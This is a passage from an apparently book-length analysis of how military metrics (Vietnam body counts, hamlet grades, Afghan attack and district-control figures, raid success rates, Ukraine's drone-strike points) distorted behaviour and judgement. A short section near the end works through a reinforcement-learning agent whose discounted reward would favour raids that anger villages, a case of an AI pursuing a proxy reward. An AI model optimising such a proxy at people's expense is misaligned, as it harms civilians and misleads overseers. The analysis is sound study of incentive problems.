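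A weapon that combines learned parts with fixed rules needs both kinds of test, and testers have to run the parts together. In the lorry example, testing the classifier on single pictures would show a 5 per cent error rate, but testers would see the 64 per cent only if they let the drone choose where to fly.

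## Body counts and hamlet scores in Vietnam

In Vietnam, the US Army judged the war by scores, much as it later judged Patriot crews by how well they performed set drills. Soldiers and advisers produced the scores, and commanders used them to promote officers, report progress to Washington and help choose where to bomb.

In the Second World War, generals could follow their progress on a map. In *No Sure Victory*, Daddis (2009) describes how Allied commanders in Normandy counted troops ashore, ground taken and Germans killed or captured, all of which brought victory closer. The American ground troops who arrived in South Vietnam in 1965 were fighting regular soldiers from North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, southern communist insurgents who often lived among the villagers. They had no front line to push forward, so holding ground no longer showed who was winning.

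The US government had also ruled out large ground invasions of North Vietnam and Laos. Moïse writes in *The War in Numbers* that the military therefore put much of its hope in attrition, inflicting losses faster than the enemy could replace them. Counting enemy dead seemed the most direct way to tell whether this was working.

### The crossover point

The theory behind attrition was simple bookkeeping:

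change in enemy strength = new recruits + troops arriving from the North − losses.

At the crossover point, losses exceed the two additions to enemy strength, and the enemy force begins to shrink. American commanders hoped the communists would abandon the war once they saw they could not win it.

At a summit in Honolulu in February 1966, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, the goal of wearing down enemy forces as fast as they could put men into the field. They also set goals for the share of the population living in secure areas, but Westmoreland thought attrition had to come first. Daddis rejects the common claim that the Army measured only bodies.

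In 1966, enemy losses were far below the crossover point. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) collects papers by the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office. One of them, using a method it describes as crude, estimates that enemy combat units lost about 44,900 people in 1966. Their strength still rose from 92,300 to 112,900, so about 65,500 people must have joined. Losses would have had to rise by 46 per cent, with no increase in replacements, just to stop the growth.

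Westmoreland believed that his forces had reached the crossover point in March 1967. *Crossover Points* recounts that when he discussed his request for more troops with President Lyndon Johnson the next month, Johnson asked, "When we add divisions, can't the enemy add divisions?" The exchange exposed a weakness in the theory of attrition, which could work only if North Vietnam was unable or unwilling to send more troops.

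The enemy could also influence its own losses. Another Systems Analysis paper found that the enemy's loss rate had apparently changed little between late 1965 and late 1966, even though armed helicopters were flying twice as many sorties and ground troops were conducting far more operations. One explanation is that communist units could often choose whether to stand and fight.

The command in Saigon also needed a reliable figure for enemy strength but did not have one. Moïse reports that the command's estimate for guerrillas and militia stayed at 112,760 from May 1966 to October 1967. When the head of intelligence proposed much higher figures in May 1967, Westmoreland blocked them because he feared how the press, Congress and the president would react. In October the official total fell from 295,840 to 235,852 because staff had stopped counting the militias and political workers.

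When the communists launched the Tet Offensive across South Vietnam on 31 January 1968, the command estimated that North Vietnamese units in the South had 55,744 troops. It later raised the figure for that date to 93,501, so it had missed 40 per cent of them. Moïse thinks an honest estimate might have made commanders take warnings of the offensive more seriously.

### From the battlefield to headquarters

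An enemy death usually entered the statistics when a unit reported a body. A Systems Analysis paper of November 1967 lists the obstacles to counting. The enemy carried away its dead when it could, jungle and swamp hid others, and snipers made searching dangerous. Nobody could count the bodies in many places hit by artillery and aircraft. The paper adds that the pressure to exaggerate was very strong when an honest count would have made a battle look like a failure.

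Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded American forces in the 1991 Gulf War, led a battalion in Vietnam. He recalled that after a battle people would radio him for a body count, and when he said he didn't know, they told him to make one up. Eventually he would say 250 so that they would stop asking.

An officer could lose a promotion over a low body count. Douglas Kinnard, an artillery officer who served two tours in Vietnam, once overheard a colonel tell a general that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. The general replied that brigade commanders were not getting harder to find, according to *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013).

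*A My Lai a Month* (Turse, 2008) quotes a 1970 internal Army report on units whose rest periods, leave and medals depended on the body count. The report concluded that the pressure to kill indiscriminately, or at least to report every Vietnamese casualty as an enemy, "would seem to be practically irresistible". Either practice would raise a unit's count. Moïse writes that officers commonly counted civilians who had died in crossfire as enemy troops.

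Headquarters then added an estimate of uncounted losses, assuming that for every 100 reported dead, another 28 had died of wounds elsewhere or been permanently disabled. By 1967 it had raised that figure to 35. Systems Analysis had used 50, but in early 1967 it adopted new assumptions agreed at an intelligence conference, which changed its estimate of average weekly losses in 1966.

| Weekly enemy losses, 1966 | Old estimate | New estimate |
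|---|---|---|
| Bodies counted | 1,070 | 1,070 |
| Died of wounds or disabled | 535 | 375 |
| Captured | 185 | 40 |
| Defectors and deserters | 490 | 245 |
| Total | 2,280 | 1,730 |

The total fell by 24 per cent although the body count stayed the same. The old figure for captures had included everyone troops detained. Some detainees turned out to be innocent civilians, and others were defectors, whom the table counted again in the next row. The old figure for defectors had also included one assumed, unrecorded deserter for each recorded defector, and the conference found no evidence to justify that assumption.

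The addition for deaths from wounds may also have counted some fighters twice. According to a letter to Johnson published by the State Department, the command's intelligence staff believed the body count already included many seriously wounded fighters who had died near the battlefield.

The command tried to check the total against 70 captured enemy documents that recorded units' strength and losses. It estimated about 58,000 combat deaths in 1966, close to the official count of 55,524. Systems Analysis found that the same documents supported a wide range of answers. Using a later estimate of enemy strength raised the result to 63,600. Correcting for the many documents that covered several months of losses instead of one then cut it to about 44,000. The check made it less likely that the official count was wildly wrong, but could not show whether it was too high or too low.

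### Kinnard's survey of the generals

Kinnard became a political scientist after he left the Army. In 1974 he sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, and promised them anonymity. According to Frank Jones of the US Army War College, 64 per cent replied, or about 111 generals. Of these, 61 per cent said that body counts were "often inflated", and 55 per cent considered the kill ratio, which compares enemy deaths with deaths on one's own side, a misleading way to estimate progress.

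According to History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*, one general called the false reporting "a blot on the honor of the Army". Others wrote that commanders had lied to keep their posts and that soldiers had died on missions to count bodies.

The 61 per cent is about 68 people, or 39 per cent of everyone Kinnard asked, and generals with complaints may have been more likely to reply. Even so, dozens of the officers who had overseen the counts did not believe them. The survey does not measure how inflated the counts were. Kinnard's obituary quotes him as saying that 61 per cent had called the counts "grossly exaggerated", which is stronger than the wording Jones gives.

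### Operation Speedy Express

The 9th Infantry Division conducted Operation Speedy Express in the crowded Mekong Delta between December 1968 and May 1969. It reported killing 10,899 enemies and losing 267 Americans, but it captured only 748 weapons, or one for every 14 to 15 reported enemy deaths. According to Turse, Major General Julian Ewell, who commanded the division until April, pressed his officers hard for high body counts.

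The American command later confirmed the ratio and said that many of the dead were unarmed guerrillas. It added that helicopters had inflicted many of the casualties and that many had occurred at night. Both facts could help explain why troops recovered so few weapons, but they also mean that the shooters often had a poor view of their targets.

A soldier who signed himself "Concerned Sergeant" gave a different explanation in letters to Army leaders. He wrote that troops shot anyone who ran, and that helicopters hovered over farmers until they panicked and fled. Units explained the missing weapons by saying bullets had destroyed them or they had fallen into canals, even in the dry season, when many canals were empty. He knew of no direct order to shoot civilians and blamed commanders' constant demands for a big body count.

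Two *Newsweek* reporters, Kevin Buckley and Alexander Shimkin, reached a similar conclusion without knowing about the letters. One American official told them that as many as 5,000 of the dead were civilians. They also found that American firepower had wounded 76 per cent of the 1,882 injured civilians treated at one provincial hospital during the operation.

Louis Janowski, an adviser in the Delta, wrote in 1970 that if 8 per cent of an area's people were Viet Cong, about 8 per cent of the people killed there by certain helicopter missions were Viet Cong too. By his account, the crews selected targets no better than chance. Counting all the dead in this example as Viet Cong would overstate enemy deaths more than twelvefold.

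Ewell and his deputy, Ira Hunt, denied being obsessed with body counts. Hunt said in 2006 that he found it unbelievable that people would shoot innocent civilians just to raise a count. But several officers who served under them described intense pressure. One, William Taylor, recalled Hunt reporting two people as Viet Cong dead after a helicopter gunner shot them in a rice paddy. When Taylor asked how he knew they were Viet Cong, Hunt cited their black pajamas, which Taylor had thought farmers also wore.

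Even if 5,000 of the dead were civilians, there would still be nearly eight reported enemies for each weapon. Unarmed guerrillas, lost weapons and invented deaths may therefore each explain part of the gap. The ratio alone doesn't show how much each contributed, but the testimony and hospital records make it very hard to believe that nearly everyone in the count was a combatant. The Army never completed an investigation of the sergeant's claims, and its records show no court-martial of anyone in the division for killing civilians during the operation.

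### The Hamlet Evaluation System

From 1967, the United States also used the Hamlet Evaluation System to grade South Vietnam's hamlets, the small settlements that made up its villages. An A meant the government was in firm control and provided services such as schools and health care. A D meant a strong Viet Cong presence at night, and an E meant the Viet Cong dominated the hamlet after dark. Hamlets the Viet Cong controlled outright were put in a separate category, VC.

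At first, American district advisers chose the hamlet grades themselves, and officers whose careers depended on progress could push the grades up. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, report that two studies in 1968 found the advisers' judgements did not always match conditions on the ground. A consulting firm then designed a new version of the grading system, which computed the grades from answers to 169 questions about security, politics and the economy.

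The program sorted most of the questions into 19 groups. For each group, it began by treating the five classes from A to E as equally likely and then updated their probabilities after each answer, using Bayes's rule:

P(class | answer) = P(answer | class) · P(class) / P(answer).

It gave 5 points for an A, 4 for a B and so on down to 1 for an E, calculated the average, and rounded it to a whole number. Suppose the answers left a 60 per cent chance that a hamlet was an A, 30 per cent that it was a B and 10 per cent that it was a C. The average would be

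0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.5,

which rounds up to 5, an A. If one percentage point moved from A to B, the average would be 4.49 and the grade a B. The program then combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, into one overall grade. When it combined two, it averaged them and rounded down, so a 5 and a 4 produced a 4.

The calculation looked more objective than its inputs were. The designers surveyed military officers on how likely each answer was in each class. The officers' estimates varied widely, and the designers discarded the most extreme ones and averaged the rest.

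The grades helped officials track "pacification", the effort to bring the countryside under government control. Between January 1967 and January 1970, the share of hamlets graded A, B or C rose from 40 to 81 per cent, but fewer than 4 per cent were graded A in 1970. Under a policy that officials called "fast-and-thin", spreading some control to as many hamlets as possible took priority over strengthening existing control.

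The results looked even better when measured by population. In January 1967, the 40 per cent of hamlets graded A, B or C held 55 per cent of the people. One reason is that bombing and shelling had driven almost everyone out of some areas under Viet Cong control. People who fled to safer hamlets raised the government's share of the population, even though the government had gained no territory.

### Bombing by hamlet score

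When planners allocated air strikes, they also considered a hamlet's overall grade, along with other factors such as the positions of friendly troops and enemy movements. They scheduled most strikes in advance, according to a quota, and more than half were not based on current intelligence.

A simple comparison of bombed and unbombed hamlets cannot isolate the effect of the bombing, because planners may have chosen places where the insurgency was already growing. Dell and Querubin addressed this problem by comparing hamlets with scores just above and below a rounding threshold. Hamlets that scored 4.49 and 4.51, for example, were nearly identical, but the computer rounded their scores to different grades. If planners bombed the lower-graded hamlet more often, later differences between the two would probably be due to the bombing.

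The computer never printed or saved the unrounded scores, so officials could not easily have adjusted a hamlet's score to move it across a threshold. Dell and Querubin reconstructed the scores from surviving data tapes and from documents they found in an uncatalogued military collection. Hamlets on either side of a threshold had been similar before they received their grades. The thresholds also had no effect on bombing in 1969, when the computer calculated grades but officials did not yet circulate them.

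Once planners had the grades, hamlets just below a threshold had strikes near populated areas in 5.4 percentage points more of the months in the next quarter. Dell and Querubin's estimates imply that these hamlets also became about 3.6 points less likely to be in the more secure of two groups. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the effect of a strike every month compared with none:

3.6 / 5.4 ≈ 0.67, or 67 percentage points.

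On average, hamlets had strikes in 28 per cent of months. Bombing at that rate reduced the chance of high security by about 0.67 × 28 = 19 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 5 to 32 points, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

Dell and Querubin also estimated what happened up to the American withdrawal, again comparing average bombing with none.

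| Outcome | Average across hamlets | Effect of bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Village has an active Viet Cong guerrilla squad | 38% | +27 points |
| Viet Cong political organisation is active | 25% | +25 points |
| Viet Cong attack local forces, officials or civilians in a given month | 16% | +9 points |
| Local government collects taxes | 70% | −25 points |
| Hamlet has access to a primary school | 88% | −16 points |

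The guerrillas were local people, so insurgents moving in from elsewhere cannot explain the squads' growth. Interviews and memoirs suggest that grievances over civilian deaths led some survivors to join the Viet Cong.

The grades then caused the mistake to recur. Bombing made a hamlet less secure. The next quarter's answers reflected this and lowered the hamlet's grade, which made further bombing more likely.

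This loop could occur without anyone cheating. A grade could correctly show that a hamlet had become less secure and still lead planners to bomb it, because they assumed that firepower would weaken the insurgency. The grades would have been harmless if planners had responded to low ones with the right kind of help. More accurate grades could even have increased the damage by identifying insecure hamlets more reliably.

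The study measures the effect on hamlets that planners bombed because of a marginally lower grade, so it provides little evidence about strikes on targets identified from good intelligence. Much of its evidence also comes from the hamlet reports, in which advisers could have exaggerated Viet Cong activity to justify the bombing. But records of American troop operations and surveys of Vietnamese citizens also support the study's findings.

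### What honest figures would have changed

Commanders in a war without a front needed some way to judge progress, and without counts they would have had only anecdotes. The total body count may also have been more accurate than the individual reports it was based on. Moïse argues that deaths nobody could count, from shelling, bombing and disease, at least roughly balanced the deaths that units invented. He thinks the hamlet grades were probably more realistic than the body count or the estimates of enemy strength. The grades recorded the government's losses in early 1968 and its recovery later that year.

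Another defence of body counts is that a biased measure can still show a trend, provided the bias stays constant. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 b*, part of the Pentagon's secret history of the war, describes the overstatement of enemy losses as reasonably consistent. If every report is 30 per cent too high, a real rise of 10 per cent still appears as 10 per cent. But an ambitious new commander could change the level of exaggeration. Under Ewell, the 9th Division's reported kill ratio reached 76 to 1 in March 1969, against a historical American average of 10 to 1.

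People who read the figures carefully did learn from them. In October 1963 the State Department's intelligence bureau used the kind of statistics McNamara trusted to show that the war was going badly. McNamara was furious and asked Rusk to make sure it never happened again. Two months later he admitted that the bureau was right.

Independent inspectors could have reduced false reporting, but they would not have stopped units from changing their behaviour to improve their scores. In 1964, American advisers began to judge South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched. A Vietnamese officer recalled that crews moved to crowded fishing grounds, where they could search many boats quickly, and away from areas where they were more likely to find the Viet Cong. Their reports could still have been entirely accurate, so the remedy is to change what earns credit, for example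 by giving more weight to searches in areas where smuggling is likely.

Neither remedy would have made the strategy of attrition work. Time's *Books* reports that Alain Enthoven, who ran the Systems Analysis office, later wrote with his colleague Wayne Smith that the enemy had enough manpower to fight on for years even if the inflated figures were true. Accurate counts would only have given commanders a better measure of a failing strategy.

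The belief that bombing would weaken the insurgency was easier to test. Dell and Querubin found similar results with an ordinary statistical comparison that did not use the rounding thresholds, and Pentagon analysts could have run one on the tapes they already had. Defenders of the bombing could have objected that the planes went where the Viet Cong were already gaining. A trial that left some low-graded hamlets unbombed would have answered that objection.

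## Measuring progress in the Iraq and Afghanistan wars

Campaign assessment measures whether a military campaign is moving towards its aims. According to Mushen and Schroden's *Are We Winning?* (2014), a history of the subject from the research organisation CNA, American officials had dismissed their own version of it as useless by the end of the Vietnam War. They had little reason to revive it during the rest of the Cold War, but the insurgencies in Iraq and Afghanistan gave them one.

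Progress in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was fairly easy to assess, because staff could track their units' location and condition and the damage they had done. After Saddam Hussein's government fell, the aim became an Iraqi government that could survive without foreign troops, and the United States and NATO later adopted much the same aim in Afghanistan. While foreign troops remained, nobody could directly observe whether either government would survive without them, so staff relied on proxies. Each of the main proxies could improve without any progress towards the aim.

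| Indicator | What an improvement might mean | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer attacks | The insurgents are weaker | They control the area and have nobody to fight |
| More enemy killed | The insurgency is running out of fighters | It has more fighters to lose, or units are counting civilians |
| More districts under government control | The government's authority is spreading | Staff have changed the criteria |
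| More local troops trained | The army can soon fight alone | Recruits are deserting almost as fast as they arrive |
| More aid money spent | Public services are improving | Projects cost more than they should |

*Fundamental Flaws in COIN Doctrine* (2010), an article on Military.com, rejects ground seized, enemy killed, weapons caches found and aid money spent as reliable measures of success. It adds that, nine years into the war, neither the commanders in Afghanistan nor the Pentagon had settled on better ones.

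Counts of attacks are especially hard to interpret. In ASIS International's *Measuring Effectiveness in Counterinsurgency* (2012), the counterinsurgency specialist David Kilcullen calls using them one of the biggest mistakes in assessment, because a force with more troops will meet more incidents. Suppose the Taliban run a valley unopposed, so nobody records any attacks. A company of soldiers moves in and is attacked 30 times in its first month. By autumn it has made the valley fairly safe, and the monthly count is down to five. When the company leaves, the Taliban return and the count drops to zero. The villagers were safer in the month with five attacks than in the months with none.

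ASIS International also describes a less direct indicator, the price of a banana. When roads are dangerous, traders find it harder to bring bananas to market, so the price goes up. The price is difficult to falsify because nobody in the army produces it, but a poor harvest would raise it too. The indicator would probably stop working if officers' promotions depended on it, since subsidising bananas would be a cheaper way to lower the price than making the roads safer.

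### Data in Iraq

In Iraq, staff often calculated figures simply because they had the data. Mushen and Schroden quote the military historian Frederick Kagan, who complained that the media counted American casualties and the military counted Iraqi soldiers, both of which he called "measures of convenience". Staff could count Iraqi soldiers, but they found it extremely difficult to measure how well trained and equipped those soldiers were.

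Some headquarters combined indicators into a weighted average. With equal weights, a town that scores 1 out of 5 for security and 5 for electricity averages 3, the same as a town that scores 3 for both. But the first town needs soldiers much more urgently.

From late 2006 the command in Baghdad gathered its reports into one classified database. The Marines in Anbar province kept a separate database, and staff copied its entries into the central one by hand, which created many duplicates. Analysts produced a cleaned version of the central database every week, but it appears to have been lost after the American withdrawal, while the uncorrected data survive.

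Two measures proved useful in Anbar, according to Schroden, who helped to develop them. One was the number of tips that Iraqi civilians gave about insurgents. Informers risked reprisals, so they were unlikely to come forward unless they felt fairly safe. The other was the ratio of attacks started by friendly forces to attacks started by the enemy. Insurgents are usually weaker than the army they fight, and one of their few advantages is choosing when to fight. The ratio shows whether they are losing that advantage. It also partly avoids Kilcullen's problem, because if twice as many troops lead to twice as many clashes of both types, the ratio stays the same. A unit could still improve its ratio by starting pointless firefights.

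### The fall in Taliban attacks that had not happened

On 22 January 2013 the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led coalition in Afghanistan, reported that Taliban attacks had fallen by 7 per cent in 2012. The report later disappeared from ISAF's website. After the Associated Press asked about it, ISAF admitted on 26 February that attacks had not fallen (Associated Press, *Taliban Attacks Not Down After All*, 2013).

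ISAF blamed a record-keeping error, saying that staff had not properly entered data from operations that Afghan forces carried out on their own. ISAF did not publish exact totals, but the news agency estimated from ISAF's charts that there had been more than 28,000 attacks in 2011. A 7 per cent drop would have been about 2,000 attacks.

A biased count can still show a trend if the bias stays constant, as defenders of the body count in Vietnam had argued. In Afghanistan the bias was probably growing. An ISAF spokesman, Gunter Katz, told RFE/RL that the database was becoming less accurate because Afghan forces were carrying out more operations alone. Suppose ISAF missed half of the attacks during Afghan-only operations and recorded all the others, and that the share of attacks during such operations rose from 10 per cent in one year to 24 per cent in the next. ISAF would have recorded 95 per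 cent of attacks in the first year and 88 per cent in the second, so the recorded total would have fallen by about 7 per cent even if the actual number of attacks had not changed.

Officials had cited declining violence as a sign that Afghan forces were ready to take over. If Katz's explanation is right, the handover itself helped create the evidence that it was going well.

The number of attacks was also ambiguous because ISAF counted roadside bombs that exploded but not those that soldiers found and cleared first. If patrols got better at finding bombs, the count would fall even if the Taliban planted just as many. Fewer people would die, which is an improvement, but the Taliban would be no weaker.

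Leon Panetta, then US Defense Secretary, had said in December that "violence is down". His spokesman said the error disturbed Panetta, but that these figures did not tell the full story. ISAF said its assessment of the campaign had not changed. Officials may have had stronger evidence elsewhere, but the unchanged assessment means that the figure they had repeated in public had very little influence on their own judgement.

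A week later, ISAF announced that it would stop publishing figures on Taliban attacks and would not release the corrected ones for 2012. It expected the quality of its data to decline, and it said that a tally of attacks was not the most complete measure of progress. Both reasons are sound, although the second had also applied when the tally was falling. ISAF still cited the statistic that 80 per cent of attacks took place where less than 20 per cent of Afghans lived. Attacks per person were therefore at least 16 times as frequent in those areas as in the rest of the country. This suggests that most Afghans lived in places with relatively little fighting, but it does not show who controlled those places.

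### Afghan forces and district control

The size of the Afghan army and police mattered because they were supposed to replace the foreign troops. The number of soldiers trained was a poor measure of the army's size. An army that trains 5,000 recruits a month and loses 4,000 soldiers a month to desertion, death and expired contracts can report 60,000 newly trained soldiers in a year in which it grows by only 12,000. Even the number on the rolls can be too high, because it may include "ghost soldiers", who exist only on paper while somebody collects their pay.

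The standards for judging these forces also changed. Gary Owen of the Afghanistan Analysts Network argued in 2012 that ISAF had redefined success for the Afghan army so often that it had become practically impossible to measure, according to a summary on Afghan War News. In 2019 the army and police were still below their intended strength. Small Wars Journal's introduction to a report by the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), the American watchdog for the war, adds that the United States had stopped training a group of Afghan pilots after 40 per cent of the students went absent without leave, and that Afghan casualties over the winter were 31 per cent higher than a year earlier.

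SIGAR also published the coalition's figures on who controlled Afghanistan's districts. Regional commands judged whether each of 407 districts was contested or under the control or influence of the government or the insurgents, according to SIGAR's *Operation Oversight Ep 13 Transcript*. KUOW's *The U.S. Public Will No Longer Have a Key Data Point* reports that government control fell from 72 per cent of districts in November 2015 to 54 per cent in October 2018, a drop equivalent to about 73 districts.

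The coalition also reported control by population and land area. A government that holds the cities looks stronger by share of population than by share of districts. Its share of the population can also rise without any gain in territory when villagers flee to places it controls, as happened in Vietnam. General John Nicholson, who commanded the NATO mission in 2017, called population control the "most telling" metric in a counterinsurgency. He said the Afghan government controlled about two-thirds of the population and hoped to reach 80 per cent in about two years.

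About eighteen months later, the mission told SIGAR that it had stopped making the assessments, which it said were "of limited decision-making value" to its commander. VOA reports that defence officials also said the figures did not show whether the strategy was working. SIGAR's head, John Sopko, objected in Army Times' *Classified or nonexistent* (2019) that the Taliban, the Afghans and the American military all knew who held which districts, and only American taxpayers did not. Small Wars Journal's *Latest SIGAR Quarterly Report Now Online* (2019) reproduces SIGAR's view that, despite their limitations, the assessments were the mission's only unclassified measure that consistently tracked changes in security.

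The timing looks suspicious, because the figures had been moving away from Nicholson's goal. Schroden (2019), in *Military Pressure and Body Counts in Afghanistan*, offers the less conspiratorial explanation that territory mattered less to the new commander, General Austin Miller, because he was trying to force the Taliban to negotiate. That explains why Miller would not use the figures, but it is a weaker reason to stop collecting them, since how much territory the Taliban held would affect what they could demand in negotiations.

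### Why the assessments failed

Ben Connable, a retired Marine intelligence officer at the research organisation RAND, thinks the main mistake was collecting standard figures from everywhere and combining them at headquarters. RAND's summary of his 2012 monograph, which Small Wars Journal published as *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012), blames an "overreliance" on aggregated data. He condenses the argument in a chapter of *Innovation in Operations Assessment*, a NATO book edited by Williams, Bexfield and colleagues.

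One regional command in Afghanistan required its units to report more than 400 categories of figures. A senior assessment officer in Kabul estimated that units across the country had to supply over 2,000. Many officials admitted that they had made up figures they could not reasonably obtain, though Connable thinks this was probably less common than in Vietnam. He estimates that RAND interviewed about 300 officials who produced or received the assessments, and none described the process as useful for making decisions.

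Connable credits quantitative analysis with saving thousands of lives, for example by helping to detect submarines in the Second World War and counter roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. In those cases, analysts could get accurate data that bore directly on a clear result. In a counterinsurgency, the result is vague, and the same figure may mean different things in neighbouring valleys.

Schroden, who spent years analysing the Afghan war and worked in ISAF's headquarters, agrees about the metrics but thinks replacing them would not be enough. *Why Operations Assessments Fail* (Schroden, 2011) argues that assessment in Afghanistan was "doing more harm than good". Military manuals differed on whether assessment was meant to inform the commander's decisions, grade subordinate units or prove that actions had caused results, and they gave little guidance on how to do any of this. The military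 also failed to train the people who produced or used assessments. A more recent article in Small Wars Journal similarly argues that the US Army expects credible measures of effectiveness without having built the institutions to produce them.

ISAF's assessment method also changed with its commander. In 2009 its assessment group used weighted averages, and the head of the group admitted, "Our metrics suck." General Stanley McChrystal put more weight on commanders' written judgements and tried to publish the results, but his superiors overruled him. His successor, General David Petraeus, went back to mostly numerical measures, displayed on a scale from red to green. General John Allen ordered another redesign in 2011, and these changes made it hard to compare one year's assessment with the next.

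Petraeus and McChrystal had to satisfy politicians and the public at home as well as their own planners. Mushen and Schroden write that some commanders chose metrics and shaped assessments to support the message they wanted to send. Figures chosen this way can mislead even when they are accurate.

### Two remedies, and the case for keeping numbers

Connable recommends relying more on written reports from people who know an area. His model is a February 1968 report by American advisers in Vietnam's Phong Dinh province. The advisers wrote only about what they knew, admitted what they did not know, and recommended responses to the threats they described. Connable concedes that such a report is subjective, but thinks it is no more subjective than a hamlet grade and less likely to encourage fabrication.

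Written judgements are prone to what Schroden calls the "saw tooth" effect. A new unit arrives, declares the situation worse than its predecessor reported, and then rates it better and better until it leaves. If five units in turn each raise a district's rating from 2 to 4, headquarters receives five reports of progress in a district that may not have changed.

The system Schroden helped design for Allen was meant to prevent this by using fixed standards. For each main task in the campaign plan, commands could choose one of five written descriptions for security, governance, the economy and the influence of other countries. For security, these might run from "not secure" to fully secured with little risk of reversal. The commands then explained their choice in writing. Headquarters showed every command's rating and the wording behind it, without averaging the ratings.

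Fixed wording makes reports easier to compare, but two officers may still disagree about whether a risk is "moderate" or "minimal". The commands were also assessing their own work, which Schroden accepts as a trade-off for involving the people who knew most about conditions on the ground. In 2013 ISAF dropped the part of the system that used the standards and kept the part in which staff answered broad strategic questions in prose.

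In *Operations Assessment in Afghanistan Is Broken*, Downes-Martin (2011) also calls the old process untrustworthy, but argues that regional commanders already had the authority to fix it. This view is more optimistic than Schroden's diagnosis, since a regional commander cannot rewrite the manuals or retrain the officials in Washington who read the results.

Numbers are still worth using despite these problems. *How to Measure the War* (2009), by Campbell, O'Hanlon and Shapiro, lists common advice about counterinsurgency, such as being patient and using force carefully. It argues that the advice is probably sound, but that commanders need metrics to tell whether their attempts to follow it are succeeding. Numerical claims are also easier to disprove. An audit could establish that attacks had not fallen by 7 per cent, but it could not refute Panetta's statement that the Taliban were "losing"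 overall. The district figures, though crude, recorded a decline for three years that written judgements could have softened.

Connable's approach seems better for deciding what to do in a single valley, while Schroden's seems better for comparing valleys or years. Either approach would benefit from a few metrics tied to a stated theory, such as the ratio of attacks in Anbar, as long as no one's promotion depends on those metrics.

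### The return of the body count

In 2009, the US military stopped publicising the number of Taliban it killed. Ten years later, Schroden argued that Miller's command was using body counts again, although no American leader had said so. His evidence included a press release reporting more than 1,700 insurgents killed or wounded in three weeks, and a ceremony where a Ranger battalion was credited with 1,900 "terrorists killed or captured". Military officials told the New York Times that Miller had highlighted rising Taliban deaths in recent weekly updates to the acting defense secretary. SIGAR also began reporting estimates of insurgent casualties in a classified annex, and the Afghan defence ministry posted its own tallies every day.

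This evidence shows that people were counting, but it is weaker evidence that the count guided the campaign. Operations at the time fit Schroden's reading. In 2018 the United States carried out more air strikes in Afghanistan than in the previous three years combined, and joint raids by American and Afghan commandos more than doubled over the following winter.

Schroden thinks the count made sense for Miller's strategy. If strikes were supposed to push the Taliban into negotiating, the command needed to know how much damage the strikes were doing. He calls enemy deaths an "output", a direct product of military action, whereas the outcome that mattered was a peace deal. To judge progress towards a deal, the command would also have to track the Taliban leadership's positions and concessions.

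He warned that nobody should be rewarded for the number killed, because rewards would bring back the inflated reports and indiscriminate killing of Vietnam. Counting kills without rewarding them is hard. A ceremony that honours a battalion and cites 1,900 killed or captured comes close to a reward, whatever the official policy. *Performance Measurement in Military Operations* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012) treats the problem as a conflict between information and incentives, since a measure that commanders use to learn about a war can also change how their units fight it.

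Schroden also wanted the command to count civilian casualties alongside enemy dead. In the first quarter of 2019, the United Nations recorded more civilian casualties from both air operations and search operations than in any earlier first quarter since it began systematic records.

### Raids that succeed tonight and effects that take months

*What Have We Learned from the 9/11 Wars?* (Schroden, 2026) describes how American special operations forces increased their raids and strikes from several a week to ten or more a night. They called finding the intended person a "jackpot". Published estimates of the jackpot rate range from 50 to 95 per cent. At ten raids a night, that is between about 180 and 1,800 misses a year. Some of those raids hit the homes of civilians who had little or nothing to do with the insurgency.

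Al-Qaeda shrank under this pressure. The Taliban were 30 to 50 times as numerous, less centralised and entirely Afghan. They lost thousands of commanders and perhaps 10,000 or more fighters, but still grew for most of the war. Schroden concludes that the raids were counterproductive against the Taliban. The growth alone doesn't prove this, because the Taliban might have grown faster without the raids, and he has no comparison like the one between Vietnamese hamlets on either side of a rounding threshold. But it does show that the campaign could be failing while the count of successful raids was high. An article on War on the Rocks identifies the same error in Special Operations Command's reports, the assumption that tactical results add up to strategic progress.

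He sees the same pattern in the 2026 war with Iran. The United States used AI to speed up its targeting and carried out well over 10,000 strikes, but in August Iran still controlled the Strait of Hormuz.

An agent trained on jackpots would have the same problem in a more severe form. In principle, reinforcement learning can take delayed effects into account. Suppose a raid earns 10 points tonight but angers a village, whose support for the insurgents costs 40 points 180 days later. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, the raid is worth

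10 − 0.99¹⁸⁰ × 40 ≈ 10 − 6.6 = 3.4 points,

so training would favour it. Without discounting it would be worth −30, and training would discourage it.

The designer can easily change the discount factor, but someone still has to supply the 40. In a simulator, that would require a model of how villagers respond to a mistaken raid, and Williams and colleagues' volume cites Downes-Martin's point that no numerical model of counterinsurgency exists. In a real campaign, a force making ten raids a night would make 1,800 in those 180 days. If the district then became more hostile, nobody could say with confidence which raids were responsible, or whether a change of governor had mattered more.

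Better sensors and intelligence could raise the jackpot rate, which would spare civilians. But even at a rate of 100 per cent, killing or capturing the targets might not make a settlement more likely.

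## Ukraine's points for drone strikes

Schroden warned commanders in Afghanistan against rewarding anyone for the number of enemies killed. Ukraine has openly given such rewards since August 2024. Under a programme called Army of Drones Bonus, or ePoints, units earn points for killing or wounding Russian soldiers and destroying their equipment, and exchange the points for more drones. Russia pays its bonuses in cash. *Ukraine has gamified its war effort* (Barker, 2025) reports that capturing a Leopard tank earns $12,000.

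Shevko (2025) explains in *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* that a claim normally needs two videos, one from the attacking drone as it closes in and one from a second drone that films the result. The unit uploads them to Delta, the military's battlefield-management system. The BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* describes an office in Kyiv where analysts check thousands of claims a day and class each target as hit or destroyed.

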